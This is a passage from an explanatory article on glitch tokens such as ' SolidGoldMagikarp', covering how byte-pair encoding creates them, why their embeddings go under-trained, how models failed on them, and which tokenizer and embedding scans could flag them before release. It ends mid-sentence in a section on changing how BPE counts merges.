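# Whether tokenizer and embedding scans would have caught glitch tokens such as SolidGoldMagikarp before release

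## How a token can enter a vocabulary without being learned

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that causes anomalous behaviour when it appears in a prompt. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token), a Reddit username. It is one of the 50,257 entries in the vocabulary shared by OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-3 models could not reliably repeat it. Checks that need little compute can flag likely glitch tokens by examining a vocabulary or a trained model's weights. Whether they would have caught these tokens before release depends first on how a string that a model cannot handle gets into its vocabulary.

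Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. The tokens come from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the number is the token's position on that list. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " duck" is a single token, number 22,045; a rarer word takes several. The model takes a sequence of these numbers and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

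The number 22,045 carries no information about ducks, so each token also has an embedding, a vector that starts out random and changes during training. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this vector is 768 numbers long. The model uses a token's input embedding to read it and its output embedding to score it as a candidate for the next position.

### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

Developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, usually before it. The standard method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with single characters (single bytes in GPT-2's case). It then repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose beforehand.

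Suppose the sample comes from a tiny forum with a user called zoqfan and contains only four different words: "zoqfan" six times, "fan" five times, "an" four times and "zoo" twice. The program does not merge across word boundaries. The pair "a" and "n" occurs in three of the words, 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 times, more than any other pair, so the program merges it first.

| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New token |
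|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + n | 15 | an |
| 2 | f + an | 11 | fan |
| 3 | z + o | 8 | zo |
| 4 | zo + q | 6 | zoq |
| 5 | zoq + fan | 6 | zoqfan |

At the fourth merge, "zo + q" ties with "q + fan", and the table shows the result if the program takes the leftmost pair. After five merges, the username is a single token, just as "fan" is. The procedure uses only the counts and never checks whether a string is a word or whether anyone outside the forum will ever type it.

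The piece "zoq" also stays in the vocabulary, because BPE never deletes anything. The tokenizer now turns every "zoqfan" into the one long token, so "zoq" can occur only where something other than "fan" follows it, which never happens in this sample. The pieces "an", "fan" and "zo" were also intermediate steps, but other words use them. If the tie had gone the other way, the useless leftover would have been "qfan". Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, a survey of such tokens across about two dozen models, describe the same thing in real vocabularies, where merging often leaves useless intermediate tokens.

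GPT-2's vocabulary is full of these leftovers. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the anomalous tokens they had found into nested families: "GoldMagikarp" sits inside " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitrome" inside " TheNitromeFan", and "oreAnd", "oreAndOnline" and "InstoreAndOnline" inside "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". GPT-2's vocabulary lists tokens in the order they were merged, and *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. Merges follow frequency, so two strings merged one right after the other must have been about equally frequent, and the shorter one can hardly ever have occurred without "Fan" after it.

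Fragments of ordinary words can also become tokens that rarely appear in text. GPT-2 has tokens for " practitioner" and " practitioners", which cover almost every use of a third token, " practition". *Glitch Token Catalog*, by the same author, reports finding " practition" in 13 of 20,610 files from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, mostly because of misspellings, stray line breaks and rare forms such as "practitioning".

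BPE merges pairs by their total count, regardless of how many documents they come from, so one repetitive page can be enough to create a token. The GPT-2 vocabulary contains a series of tokens made only of alternating "Ã" and "Â" characters, a common kind of encoding damage. Each token is twice as long as the one before, up to a length of 64. BPE produces such a series from a very long run of one pattern by joining the pattern to itself, then joining the result to itself, and so on. The catalogue reports 9,468 copies of the longest string in OpenWebText, spread over just 26 files, and traces them to a single website.

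For GPT-2 that tracing relies on a recreation of the text, but in one other case the original is available. The BigCode project published the text it used to train the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a family of code models, so Land and Bartolo could trace odd tokens to their sources. Several very long tokens came from a single file that demonstrates the maximum length of Java variable names by repeating a run of mock Latin. The token "Ostschwizertütsch" came from a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

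### One text for the tokenizer, another for the model

Leftover fragments would arise even if developers used exactly the same text for the tokenizer and the model. The username "zoqfan", by contrast, became a token because it occurred six times, and a model trained on the same sample would be trained on all six occurrences. It goes unlearned only if the developers train the model on other text that doesn't include the forum. The vocabulary is already fixed by then, so the token stays in it even if it never appears in the new text.

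Developers often reuse tokenizers, so Land and Bartolo's survey comes close to a natural experiment, comparing models that share a vocabulary but were trained on different text. For each model, they took the roughly 2% of the vocabulary that looked least trained and counted the tokens to which the model gave less than a 1% probability even when prompted to repeat them. GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokenizer and model on the same dataset, had 10 such tokens out of 993. OLMo v1.7, which uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on other text, had 178 out of 993. The pattern is weaker among models that use the GPT-2 tokenizer. Two of OpenAI's own GPT-2 models had 49 and 67 out of 999, while Phi-2 and GPT-J, which other developers built on the same vocabulary, had 103 and 200.

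These models also differ in size and training recipe, and some of OLMo's extra tokens are punctuation strings that have little to do with usernames. Land and Bartolo say only that the mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's is the likely cause. Still, a gap of 10 against 178 between models with the same tokenizer is hard to explain any other way. The survey's results are also awkward for the usual account, because " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, the model for which OpenAI made the vocabulary.

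### What training does to the vector of an absent token

The two embeddings of an absent token have quite different fates, and the output embedding is the less obvious of them. Write *h* for the vector that the model has computed at some point in a text, and *u* for the output embedding of one token. The token's score is the product *u* · *h*, and the model converts the scores of all tokens into probabilities. Call this token's probability *p*. Training then compares the prediction with the token that really came next and changes every output embedding by the rule

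*u* ← *u* − η (*p* − *y*) *h*

where η is a small step size and *y* is 1 if this token was the right answer and 0 if it was not. (This is plain gradient descent on the usual loss; the optimisers that developers use in practice rescale the step.) For a common token *y* is sometimes 1, and the vector moves towards the contexts in which the token belongs. For a token that never occurs, *y* is 0 every time, and the rule shrinks to *u* ← *u* − η *p* *h*. Every step pushes the vector away from whatever *h* happens to be, and so lowers the token's score there.

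At the start of training *p* is around 1 in 50,000, so each push is tiny, but one occurs at every position in the training text. All absent tokens receive nearly the same pushes, away from the average *h*, so their vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. In effect, the model has learned only to never predict these tokens. Scans of the embedding weights use this shared direction.

The model looks up a token's input vector only when the token occurs in the text, so the vector of a token that never occurs plays no part in any prediction and is never corrected. Only weight decay may still change it. This common technique keeps weights small by multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With a multiplier of 0.99999, an untouched vector would shrink to about 5% of its starting length after 300,000 steps. Land and Bartolo found that models differ in how they apply weight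 decay. The first version of OLMo didn't use it, so absent tokens kept their random starting values. OLMo v1.7 applied it to the embeddings, and the vectors of its untrained tokens are almost zero. GPT-NeoX applies it only to the weights in use at a given step, which leaves the vectors of absent tokens small but not zero.

In each of these cases, when a user types the token, the model receives a vector that carries no information about the string, and the rest of the network has not been trained on such an input. In GPT-J, for example, Rumbelow and Watkins measured how far each token's vector lies from the average of all the vectors. The distance was 0.063 for " SolidGoldMagikarp", compared with a mean of 1.003 across the vocabulary.

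All this assumes that the model has untied embeddings, meaning it uses one matrix to represent input tokens and another to score possible next tokens. GPT-J has this design, as do most of the models in Land and Bartolo's survey. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so it uses the same vector for a token in both roles. Training therefore changes the input vector of a token even if the token is absent from the training data, because the updates that teach the model never to predict the token change that same vector.

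Rumbelow and Watkins suggested early on that the vectors of most glitch tokens might have stayed very close to their starting values for lack of training. This explanation fits the input embeddings of an untied model trained without weight decay, but it cannot be quite right for GPT-2, where every training step moves even the vectors of tokens that never occur. Their measurements were also puzzling, because glitch tokens clustered unusually close to the average vector in the smallest GPT-2 model but tended to lie unusually far from it in the largest.

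### The counting forum

Most of the strings behind GPT-2's glitch tokens come from huge amounts of repetitive text produced by people or machines. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a later post in the series that announced the discovery, traces them to the inner workings of an online shop, Minecraft error logs, Kerbal Space Program saved games, and a Japanese mobile game about dragons. The most famous group comes from r/counting, a section of Reddit whose members count upwards together, each comment giving the next number. *Counting counters*, cutonbuminband's analysis of the forum's records, calls it "a collaborative incremental game".

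The forum's top-ranked user, davidjl123, made 163,477 posts, according to developer Simon Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. The token is " davidjl", without the digits, because GPT-2's tokenizer separates letters from digits before it merges anything. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* reports that the usernames Adinida, Smartstocks and SolidGoldMagikarp entered the vocabulary from the same forum.

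Anyone can check that these strings are tokens and that they match the names of prolific counters. How they got from the forum into the vocabulary has to be inferred, because OpenAI has not released the training text for either GPT-2 or its tokenizer. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper describes the model's training text as web pages linked in well-received Reddit posts, and mentions no separate text for the tokenizer. Willison therefore writes only that the posts "presumably" ended up in older training data.

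The inference is still strong, and the best evidence for it is the order of the merges. BPE always merges the most frequent remaining pair, so a token was at least as frequent when BPE created it as any token with a higher number. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453, ahead of " Kardashian" at 48,099 and " antagonists" at 50,178. If OpenAI ran the standard procedure, one Reddit member's username occurred in the tokenizer's training text at least as often as the surname Kardashian. Yet *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports a count of zero in OpenWebText for both " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "GoldMagikarp", the piece that would appear if the name had no space before it. Either OpenWebText fails to match GPT-2's training text in this respect, or the tokenizer's text contained many Reddit pages that the model's text did not. The second is much more likely, because OpenAI collected the pages that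 Reddit linked to and not Reddit's own threads.

How the names got into the tokenizer's training text is less certain. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* points to the forum's "Hall of Counters", a chart of the top contributors. But a chart prints each name once, and a name must appear very often to rank above " Kardashian". Comment pages look like a better source because they print the author's name above every number, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Total absence from the model's training data also doesn't explain every glitch token. " petertodd", the handle of a Bitcoin developer and one of the strangest glitch tokens in GPT-3, appears 29 times in OpenWebText, so similar training text would have contained it, if only rarely.

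## What was found in 2023, and what counts as a glitch token

Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by accident in January 2023. They were working on an interpretability method, which studies what a model has learned by searching for a prompt that produces a chosen output. They sorted the token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J into groups with k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Most groups contained tokens with related meanings. But when they listed the tokens nearest to each centre, the same odd strings kept appearing in one group after another.

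Rumbelow and Watkins discovered that models malfunctioned on these strings only when they put the strings into prompts for GPT-3 models. Nothing in the clustering had suggested it. They worked mainly with davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and asked it to repeat each string. They set the temperature to 0, so that the most probable next token is always picked and the same prompt should always give the same answer.

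Rumbelow and Watkins first listed 73 tokens and eventually found 374. They classed 133 of these as "truly weird". They called the other 241 "merely confused" because ChatGPT or davinci-instruct-beta could reproduce them, though the two models could not both do so easily when the token stood alone. Rumbelow and Watkins describe their search as somewhat ad hoc and their definition of "truly weird" as somewhat fuzzy, so the count of 133 depends on their judgment and on the two models they used.

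### What the models produced

Most of the strange outputs came from twelve versions of one request, such as "Please can you repeat back the string … to me?", which differed only in wording and quotation marks. The model often answered with a different word, most famously "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp". *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same answer from text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model.

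The models returned some substitutes repeatedly. Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of their many thousands of completions contained the string " newcom", an ordinary token that the models repeat without trouble. The fragments "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also came up regularly, though much less often. Sometimes the substitute was another glitch token. When asked for "龍喚士", davinci-instruct-beta could produce " Dragonbound", but a request for " Dragonbound" always produced "Deity". With the longer tokens, ChatGPT sometimes returned only part of the string.

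Other answers seemed evasive, such as "You are not authorized to access this information." A few were insults. Li and colleagues report that text-davinci-003 replied "You're a fucking idiot" to a token made of question marks and hyphens. Some answers stopped after the opening quotation mark. In the comments under the second post, Watkins suggested that the model might be producing the end-of-text marker instead of the string.

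Many prompts also gave different answers on different runs, even at temperature 0, probably because of rounding. Servers do not always carry out a model's arithmetic in exactly the same way, and the tiny differences that result can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Such near-ties will be more common if a glitch token leaves no candidate clearly more probable than the rest.

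The failures affected ordinary questions as well as artificial tasks like repeating strings. When Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome, the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome" and the model answered correctly. When they deleted the space before the name, "The Nitrome" became the single token " TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes. The model had learned about the studio but could not use that knowledge when given the new token.

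The same mechanism explains why some early readers could not reproduce the failures. One found that ChatGPT repeated the strings correctly when they were not in quotation marks. Watkins replied that the quotation marks change the tokens. Directly after a quotation mark, "rawdownload" is a single glitch token, but after a space the tokenizer splits it into the common tokens " raw" and "download". A user can therefore type the same name many times without triggering the glitch, depending on the characters around it.

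Rumbelow and Watkins also tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, the models in which they had first seen the strings. These models are not trained to follow instructions, so asking them to repeat a string is a poor test. Instead, Rumbelow and Watkins showed the model three strings, each followed by its copy, and then gave it the string to be copied. They ran this prompt on 85 anomalous tokens and, for comparison, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings.

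| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | Words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The comparison rules out the explanation that the strings are too odd to copy. Random letters and digits are at least as odd, but the tokenizer splits them into short pieces that appear very often in the models' training data. The table also shows that GPT-2 XL repeated half of the anomalous tokens, many more than GPT-J, although GPT-J is much larger. One commenter pointed to GPT-J's untied embeddings, which may be part of the reason, but GPT-2 small has tied embeddings and did about as badly.

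By 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, Watkins had reported that OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT overnight. The GPT-3 models in the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out its models, were as glitchy as before.

### Under-trained, unreachable and glitch tokens

The terms later researchers use for these tokens are easy to confuse because some describe a token's history, some its place in the tokenizer and one its effect on a model. Land and Bartolo call a token "under-trained" if the model saw it rarely or never in training, and "untrained" only if there is clear evidence that it never occurred. Such tokens can look ordinary. The tab and the carriage return are common in text files, but they seem to be untrained in GPT-2, perhaps because OpenAI removed them when cleaning the training text.

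An unreachable token is one that the tokenizer never produces from any text. The test is to convert the token's number into its string, tokenize that string and check whether the same number comes back. Unreachable tokens usually result from configuration errors or from conflicts between the BPE vocabulary and tokens that developers added by hand. Users cannot trigger one by typing, so it can hardly cause trouble in use.

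A token can be unreachable even though the model was trained on it. OLMo v1.7's tokenizer has over 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, and many of them occur in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo attribute this partly to a change in a software library, after which the tokenizer split text differently and no longer produced these tokens.

A partial UTF-8 token contains bytes that do not form a complete character. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, stores an English letter as one byte and most other characters as two to four. GPT-2's version of BPE merges bytes, so a token can end in the middle of a Chinese character. Thirteen of the 256 possible byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so a vocabulary with a token for each of them has thirteen untrained tokens. Other partial tokens are in constant use as pieces of characters that have no token of their own. Land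 and Bartolo leave partial tokens out of their tests because they cannot be displayed as text, and so cannot be included in the usual prompt for the model to repeat.

None of these terms says how a model behaves. "Glitch token" does, and in this sense a token is a glitch token only for a particular model and a particular task. Li and colleagues make this explicit with a score. They give the model a set of tasks involving the token *t*, mark each answer 1 if it matches the expected one and 0 if it does not, and define

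*C*(*t*) = −(sum of the marks)

A token is a glitch token if its score is at or above a chosen threshold. The model is asked to repeat the token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length in characters. A token scores −3 if the model does all three correctly, and the threshold is −2, so a single failure makes it a glitch token. Which tokens count therefore depends on the choice of tasks and threshold.

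### Cases that test the definitions

The clearest glitch tokens are both under-trained and badly handled by the model, so the choice of term makes little difference for them. It matters when a token has only one of these properties.

A token can be under-trained and still work. Nearly 2,000 of the 2,540 Llama 3 8B tokens that Land and Bartolo selected as most likely to be under-trained passed their repeat test. But passing is limited evidence that a token works, because a token fails only if its probability stays below 1% in each of three prompts that practically force the model to repeat it. The first prompt, for example, shows a device that has already copied the same string many times. Land and Bartolo warn that some tokens pass this test and still cause wrong outputs in other prompts.

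The fragment "ignty" is harder to classify. It is on the list of "merely confused" tokens, and a model asked to repeat it tends to answer "sovereignty". That answer is wrong, but it shows that the model has learned which word the token belongs to. The list includes many other word endings, such as "olkien", "imbabwe" and "kefeller", and it would be strange to group them with SolidGoldMagikarp, a username that the model repeats as "distribute". These endings almost never stand alone in ordinary text, so a model has little reason to learn to treat them as separate strings. They may well be under-trained in that narrow sense, but a user is unlikely to come across the problem. "oreAnd" is also on the list, although longer tokens built from it, such as "InstoreAndOnline", are among the best-known glitch tokens.

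Control tokens can fail in the opposite way, by being trained when they should not be. Developers add these tokens by hand to mark, for example, the beginning of a text, and often include spare ones for later use. A spare token should be untrained, so its lack of training is not a defect. But Land and Bartolo found that some of these tokens, such as the placeholder for a hidden word, had been seen in training. This probably happened because programmers write the placeholder in code and in guides to language models, and some tokenizers convert it into the control token. The weights of Jamba, a model from AI21, clearly show that it was trained on the marker that opens a text, but the marker's probability in the repeat test never rises above about 1 in 100 million. A repeat test alone would therefore report a severe glitch, even though the model has learned to read this marker and never write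 it, as its developers intended.

Models can also fail on well-trained words. Land and Bartolo mention models so biased towards English that they translate a foreign word when they should repeat it. In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama 2 13B made a related mistake when it turned the German "wurden" ("became") into "werden" ("become"). Both words are among the most common in German.

### Counting glitch tokens

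Li and colleagues carried out the first large study with a purely behavioural definition. They tested seven models that used three tokenizers with 182,517 tokens between them, and found 7,895 glitch tokens. Three of the authors then sorted the tokens by hand into five types according to how the strings look:

| Type | Example | Share in text-davinci-003 | Share in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined words | ByPrimaryKey | 8% | 3% |
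| Letters that form no word | davidjl | 26% | 6% |
| Only non-letter characters | strings of brackets and quotation marks | 36% | 48% |
| Letters mixed with other characters | \GeneratedValue | 17% | 35% |
| Strings with non-ASCII characters | réalis | 13% | 8% |

They also sorted the outputs into five kinds: spelling mistakes, statements that the model cannot do the task, unrelated completions, repetitions of the question, and random characters. Random characters were the most common result in all seven models when the task was to repeat a token.

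These categories are mainly of historical interest now. They sort strings by appearance, which does little to explain why a model fails on them. Several of the examples are also not glitches in the 2023 sense. GPT-4's refusal to repeat a slur is listed as an inability, although the paper's own definition excludes refusals on safety grounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", probably because the prompt asked for hyphens.

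The paper's own frequency counts also suggest that its definition of a glitch token caught many common tokens. The tokens that Li and colleagues classed as glitches for GPT-4 made up 2.6% of all tokens in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, or almost 11 million occurrences. Leftover tokens that a model hardly ever saw in training should be close to absent from ordinary conversation, but Li and colleagues take the count as a sign that glitch tokens are a common problem in practice. The study is more convincing on how much the results vary between models. Llama 2 7B and 13B have the same vocabulary, yet only a third of the tokens that were glitches in either model were glitches in both.

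The effect of the definition is clearest in the counts for Meta's Llama 3 family. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about repairing such tokens by splitting them differently, counts 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later version trained to follow instructions. Both models have vocabularies of 128,256 entries. Like Li and colleagues, *GlitchPatch* counts any token that fails at least one of the repetition, spelling and length tasks, but it also gives counts for narrower definitions.

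| Source | Tokens tested | What counts as a failure | Count | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | 2,540 | Probability below 1% in all three repeat prompts | 556 | 0.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | 128,256 | Inexact repetition | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | 128,256 | Inexact repetition or wrong spelling | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | 128,256 | Inexact repetition, wrong spelling or wrong length | 22,026 | 17.2% |

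Dropping the spelling and length tasks removes almost half of the tokens, but the remaining count is still 21 times as high as Land and Bartolo's. The newer model version is unlikely to explain much of the gap. It also matters little that Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens. When they tested nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, the number of confirmed tokens rose only from just under 180 to 191. Some of the gap comes from partial UTF-8 tokens, which Tang and colleagues include.

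Most of the gap must come from how each paper defines a pass. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to the correct copy of a token and 40% to a copy without the leading space. Land and Bartolo would pass this token, because 30% is far above their 1% threshold. Tang and colleagues take only the model's most probable answer and require it to match the token byte for byte, so the same token would fail.

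Spelling and length are doubtful tests of a glitch. A model receives " Kardashian" as a single number, not as ten letters, so it can count the letters only if it has learned the spelling from other text. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, which suggests that failures depend on the token and not just on a general weakness in counting. But their results for Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same vocabulary as the 8B model, weaken this argument. The number of tokens that fail only the length task is 56% lower in the larger model, while the number that fail the repetition task is only 14% lower. A large part of the length failures therefore reflects how well a model counts letters.

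The smaller counts are a better guide to how common tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp" are. The 133 "truly weird" tokens make up 0.26% of the GPT-3 vocabulary, and in the models Land and Bartolo surveyed, confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

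## Scans that need only the tokenizer and text

Before training starts, a developer can use the tokenizer, its vocabulary and the training text to test whether the tokenizer can produce every token, look for tokens nested inside longer ones, read the vocabulary by eye, and count how often each token occurs. Of these checks, only reading the vocabulary and counting tokens would have pointed directly at " SolidGoldMagikarp".

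### Decoding and re-encoding every token

The encode-decode check for unreachable tokens turns each token into text and then tokenizes that text. For GPT-2, this means processing at most 50,257 short strings, which takes very little compute.

Land and Bartolo used this check to find over 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens that the tokenizer of Cohere's Command R models never produces. In Google's Gemma models, the tokenizer split HTML tags into pieces before it could match them to their own tokens. The Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem. The check can miss unreachable tokens if the tokenizer has a bug. Stability AI changed StableLM2's tokenizer to split numbers into digits, which should have made the old multi-digit tokens unreachable, but a configuration error at first hid this from the check.

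A similar loop can check whether each of the 243 byte values used in UTF-8 has a token. StarCoder2 has no token for one of these bytes, and its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-text marker.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" passes the encode-decode check. Users triggered the glitch by typing the name, so the tokenizer must be able to produce the token.

### Tokens inside longer tokens

BPE keeps the fragments it merges into longer tokens, so a long token contained in a slightly longer one is suspicious. Land and Bartolo looked for such tokens in Claude 2, whose weights are private but for which Anthropic had published a tokenizer. They found candidates such as "TrileptonPatTuple", contained in "TrileptonPatTupleMC", and "BFrontend", contained in "DVBFrontend". Some caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none had any effect in the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer.

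*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* proposes narrowing the search to fragments whose token numbers are close to that of the longer token, as with " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan". This would miss some useless fragments, because a fragment shared by two common words can have a number far from both. For example, " practition" is number 17,629, more than 6,000 places before " practitioners" at 24,068. BPE created " practition" earlier because its count included both "practitioner" and "practitioners", while each full word had only part of that count.

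The method also misses the longest token in each family, because no other token contains it. It would flag "GoldMagikarp" (number 42,202) but not " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43,453), and the gap of 1,251 places between them would make even "GoldMagikarp" a weak candidate. To find " SolidGoldMagikarp", someone would have to check the rest of the family.

### Reading the vocabulary by eye

Sorting the vocabulary by length brings many of the strange strings together. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" has 23 characters, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" has 18 including its leading space, the same number as "telecommunications". A reader may not know what the first two strings are but can see that they aren't words.

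Reading the vocabulary can also expose bugs in text processing. The vocabulary of Yi, a family of Chinese and English models, includes "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Land and Bartolo suspect that the stray "n" comes from faulty handling of line breaks, which programmers write as "\n". In GPT-4o's vocabulary they found what looks like an advertisement for a Chinese lottery app. A commenter on the post *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* estimates that about a third of GPT-4o's Chinese tokens are spam. The estimate is informal, but anyone who reads Chinese can check it against public lists of those tokens.

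Reading the token list can miss rare strings because their appearance does not reliably show how rare they are. "ortunately" looks like any other word ending, yet it is a glitch token in GPT-2. The token made of a quotation mark, a full stop and an opening bracket looks odd, but *Glitch Token Catalog* reports it in 19,219 of OpenWebText's 20,610 files. Such strings come mostly from references in Wikipedia articles.

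### Counting tokens in the training text

To replace this impression with a number, the developer runs the tokenizer over the cleaned training text, counts how often each token appears, and sorts the vocabulary from the lowest count upwards. Tokenizing the text takes the most computation, but training the model requires it anyway.

It is important to count tokens and not strings. A text search for " practition" would find every "practitioner" and make the fragment look common. *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* gives counts for several such fragments in OpenWebText, based on the tokenizer's output:

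| Fragment | Files with the fragment | Word containing it | Files with the word | Fragment in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 13 | " practitioners" | 14,646 | Glitches |
| "ortunately" | 14 | "Fortunately" | 15,667 | Glitches |
| " volunte" | 34 | " volunteers" | 20,284 | Mostly normal |
| " behavi" | 65 | " behavior" | 20,609 | Mostly normal |

Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports that 99 tokens in the GPT-2 vocabulary never occur in OpenWebText. He gives the figure in a comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins's post announcing their discovery. The 99 tokens are about 0.2% of the vocabulary, few enough to read in minutes. At least thirteen of them should be harmless, because they stand for byte values that valid text cannot contain.

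OpenWebText is only an imitation of GPT-2's training text, however. Its makers followed OpenAI's published description but had neither its list of pages nor its cleaning code. This hardly matters for common words, but the count for a string that comes mostly from one place can depend on a single page. The token "@#&" occurs 3,331 times in OpenWebText, and all but 32 of those are in one file, which contains a script for a Minecraft add-on. A token with a count of zero in OpenWebText could have occurred thousands of times in the original, and only OpenAI could have checked. OpenWebText is an even weaker guide to GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on much more text from other sources.

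### Absent from training, or only rare?

The usual explanation for glitch tokens is that developers removed the tokens' sources from the text before training the model. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* calls this explanation unlikely for most glitch tokens, but leaves the argument to a later post. The catalogue traces one such token, "EStreamFrame", to a Python library for Steam, the games platform. A suggestion on the page of *SolidGoldMagikarp III* was that it came from the product pages of an online shop, perhaps one selling bicycle frames, and that such pages were among the text removed.

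The best evidence for this view is the catalogue's file counts for at least thirty strings that its author or Rumbelow and Watkins describe as glitch tokens. Seven of these are absent from OpenWebText, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", "GoldMagikarp" and "EStreamFrame". The other 23 occur in at least one file. Some of them clearly did not come from a removed source. For example, " practition" comes from scattered misspellings and line breaks that OpenAI's own text must also have contained.

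The catalogue offers a different explanation, that a model learns to ignore a token that doesn't help predict what comes next, even if the token is fairly common. The model then fails when a prompt such as "What is the nature of …?" directs all its attention to that token. The author tested this by inserting a long run of "ÃÂ" into "Paris is the capital of" and letting GPT-2 continue. In one sample GPT-2 continued with France, as if the characters weren't there, but in another it described the capital of an Arab country. Without the extra characters, it also gave two answers, France and the European Union. Because GPT-2's answers vary even without the inserted characters, a handful of samples can't show whether the explanation is right.

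The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Six of the 23 tokens that do occur appear in five files or fewer, and the catalogue itself reports that most documented glitch tokens are rare. A model trained on a few instances of a token has little more chance to learn it than a model trained on none. The evidence supports a weaker version of the usual explanation, in which most glitch tokens were rare in training and only some were absent.

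### Choosing a threshold

If most glitch tokens are rare and not absent, a scan that flags only counts of zero will miss most of them. A higher threshold catches more but also flags tokens that work. The thirty tokens show how quickly this happens, with " volunte" and " behavi" as examples of fragments that mostly behave normally:

| Flag a token if it occurs in at most | Glitch tokens caught | Glitch tokens missed | Working fragments flagged |
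|---|---|---|---|
| 0 files | 7 of 30 | 23 | Neither |
| 15 files | 15 of 30 | 15 | Neither |
| 50 files | 21 of 30 | 9 | " volunte" |
| 100 files | 22 of 30 | 8 | Both |
| 1,500 files | 26 of 30 | 4 | Both |

The last four are strings of brackets and punctuation that each occur in over 19,000 files. A threshold high enough to catch them all would also flag " volunteers" and " behaviour", so counting is the wrong way to find these.

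These figures probably understate how well counting works, because the catalogue covers tokens whose origin *SolidGoldMagikarp III* had left unexplained. It therefore leaves out most of the usernames and other strings with a known source. False alarms are harder to estimate, because nobody has published tests of every rare token in GPT-2. The catalogue's author tested many of the rarest and found that most glitched, but gives no numbers.

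The same author suggests that tokens start to glitch when they appear in fewer than about 15 files. This estimate is based on the four fragments in the earlier table, and any limit from 14 to 33 would separate them equally well. The limit also would not carry over to a model with more training data. GPT-4's vocabulary also contains " practition", but the author would be "extremely surprised" to see it glitch there because a larger body of text includes more misspellings. A developer would do better to test the tokens at the bottom of the sorted list and choose a limit from the results than to copy a number from another model.

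For " SolidGoldMagikarp" the choice makes no difference, at least on the imitation, since its count there is zero.

### Tracing tokens to their sources

If the training text is public, researchers can count its tokens directly instead of using an imitation. For OLMo, these counts closely match what the embedding weights indicate. Public text also shows where a rare token came from. In StarCoder2, Land and Bartolo traced tokens such as "BjKPZFq" to a single document of data encoded as letters and digits, and others to the Java file and the Wordle list.

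Public processing code can also help trace odd tokens to their source. Land and Bartolo traced odd partial tokens related to the English flag in Cohere's vocabulary to an open-source program that reads Wikipedia pages and converts pictures of flags into emoji. They contributed a fix to the program, which could improve more than one vocabulary because other developers may have used it too.

*From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) looked more closely at one of the mock-Latin tokens in StarCoder2. It contains "ipum", a misspelling of "ipsum", so even another programmer using the same placeholder text would not produce it. Many of the pieces BPE merged to build the token are under-trained too. The paper also classified the 2% of StarCoder2's tokens that looked least trained, and 44% of these were whole or partial names of variables and functions. Such names are often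 specific to one project, much as a username is to one forum.

### Changing what BPE counts

Land and Bartolo suggested limiting how much a single document can contribute to the count of a pair. Chizhov and colleagues built and tested a method along these lines, which they call Source-Attributed BPE. For each pair, the program records the total number of occurrences *F*, the number of code repositories that contain it, *R*, and the number of programming languages in which it appears, *L*. Ordinary BPE uses only *F*. The most successful variant merges the pair with the highest value of

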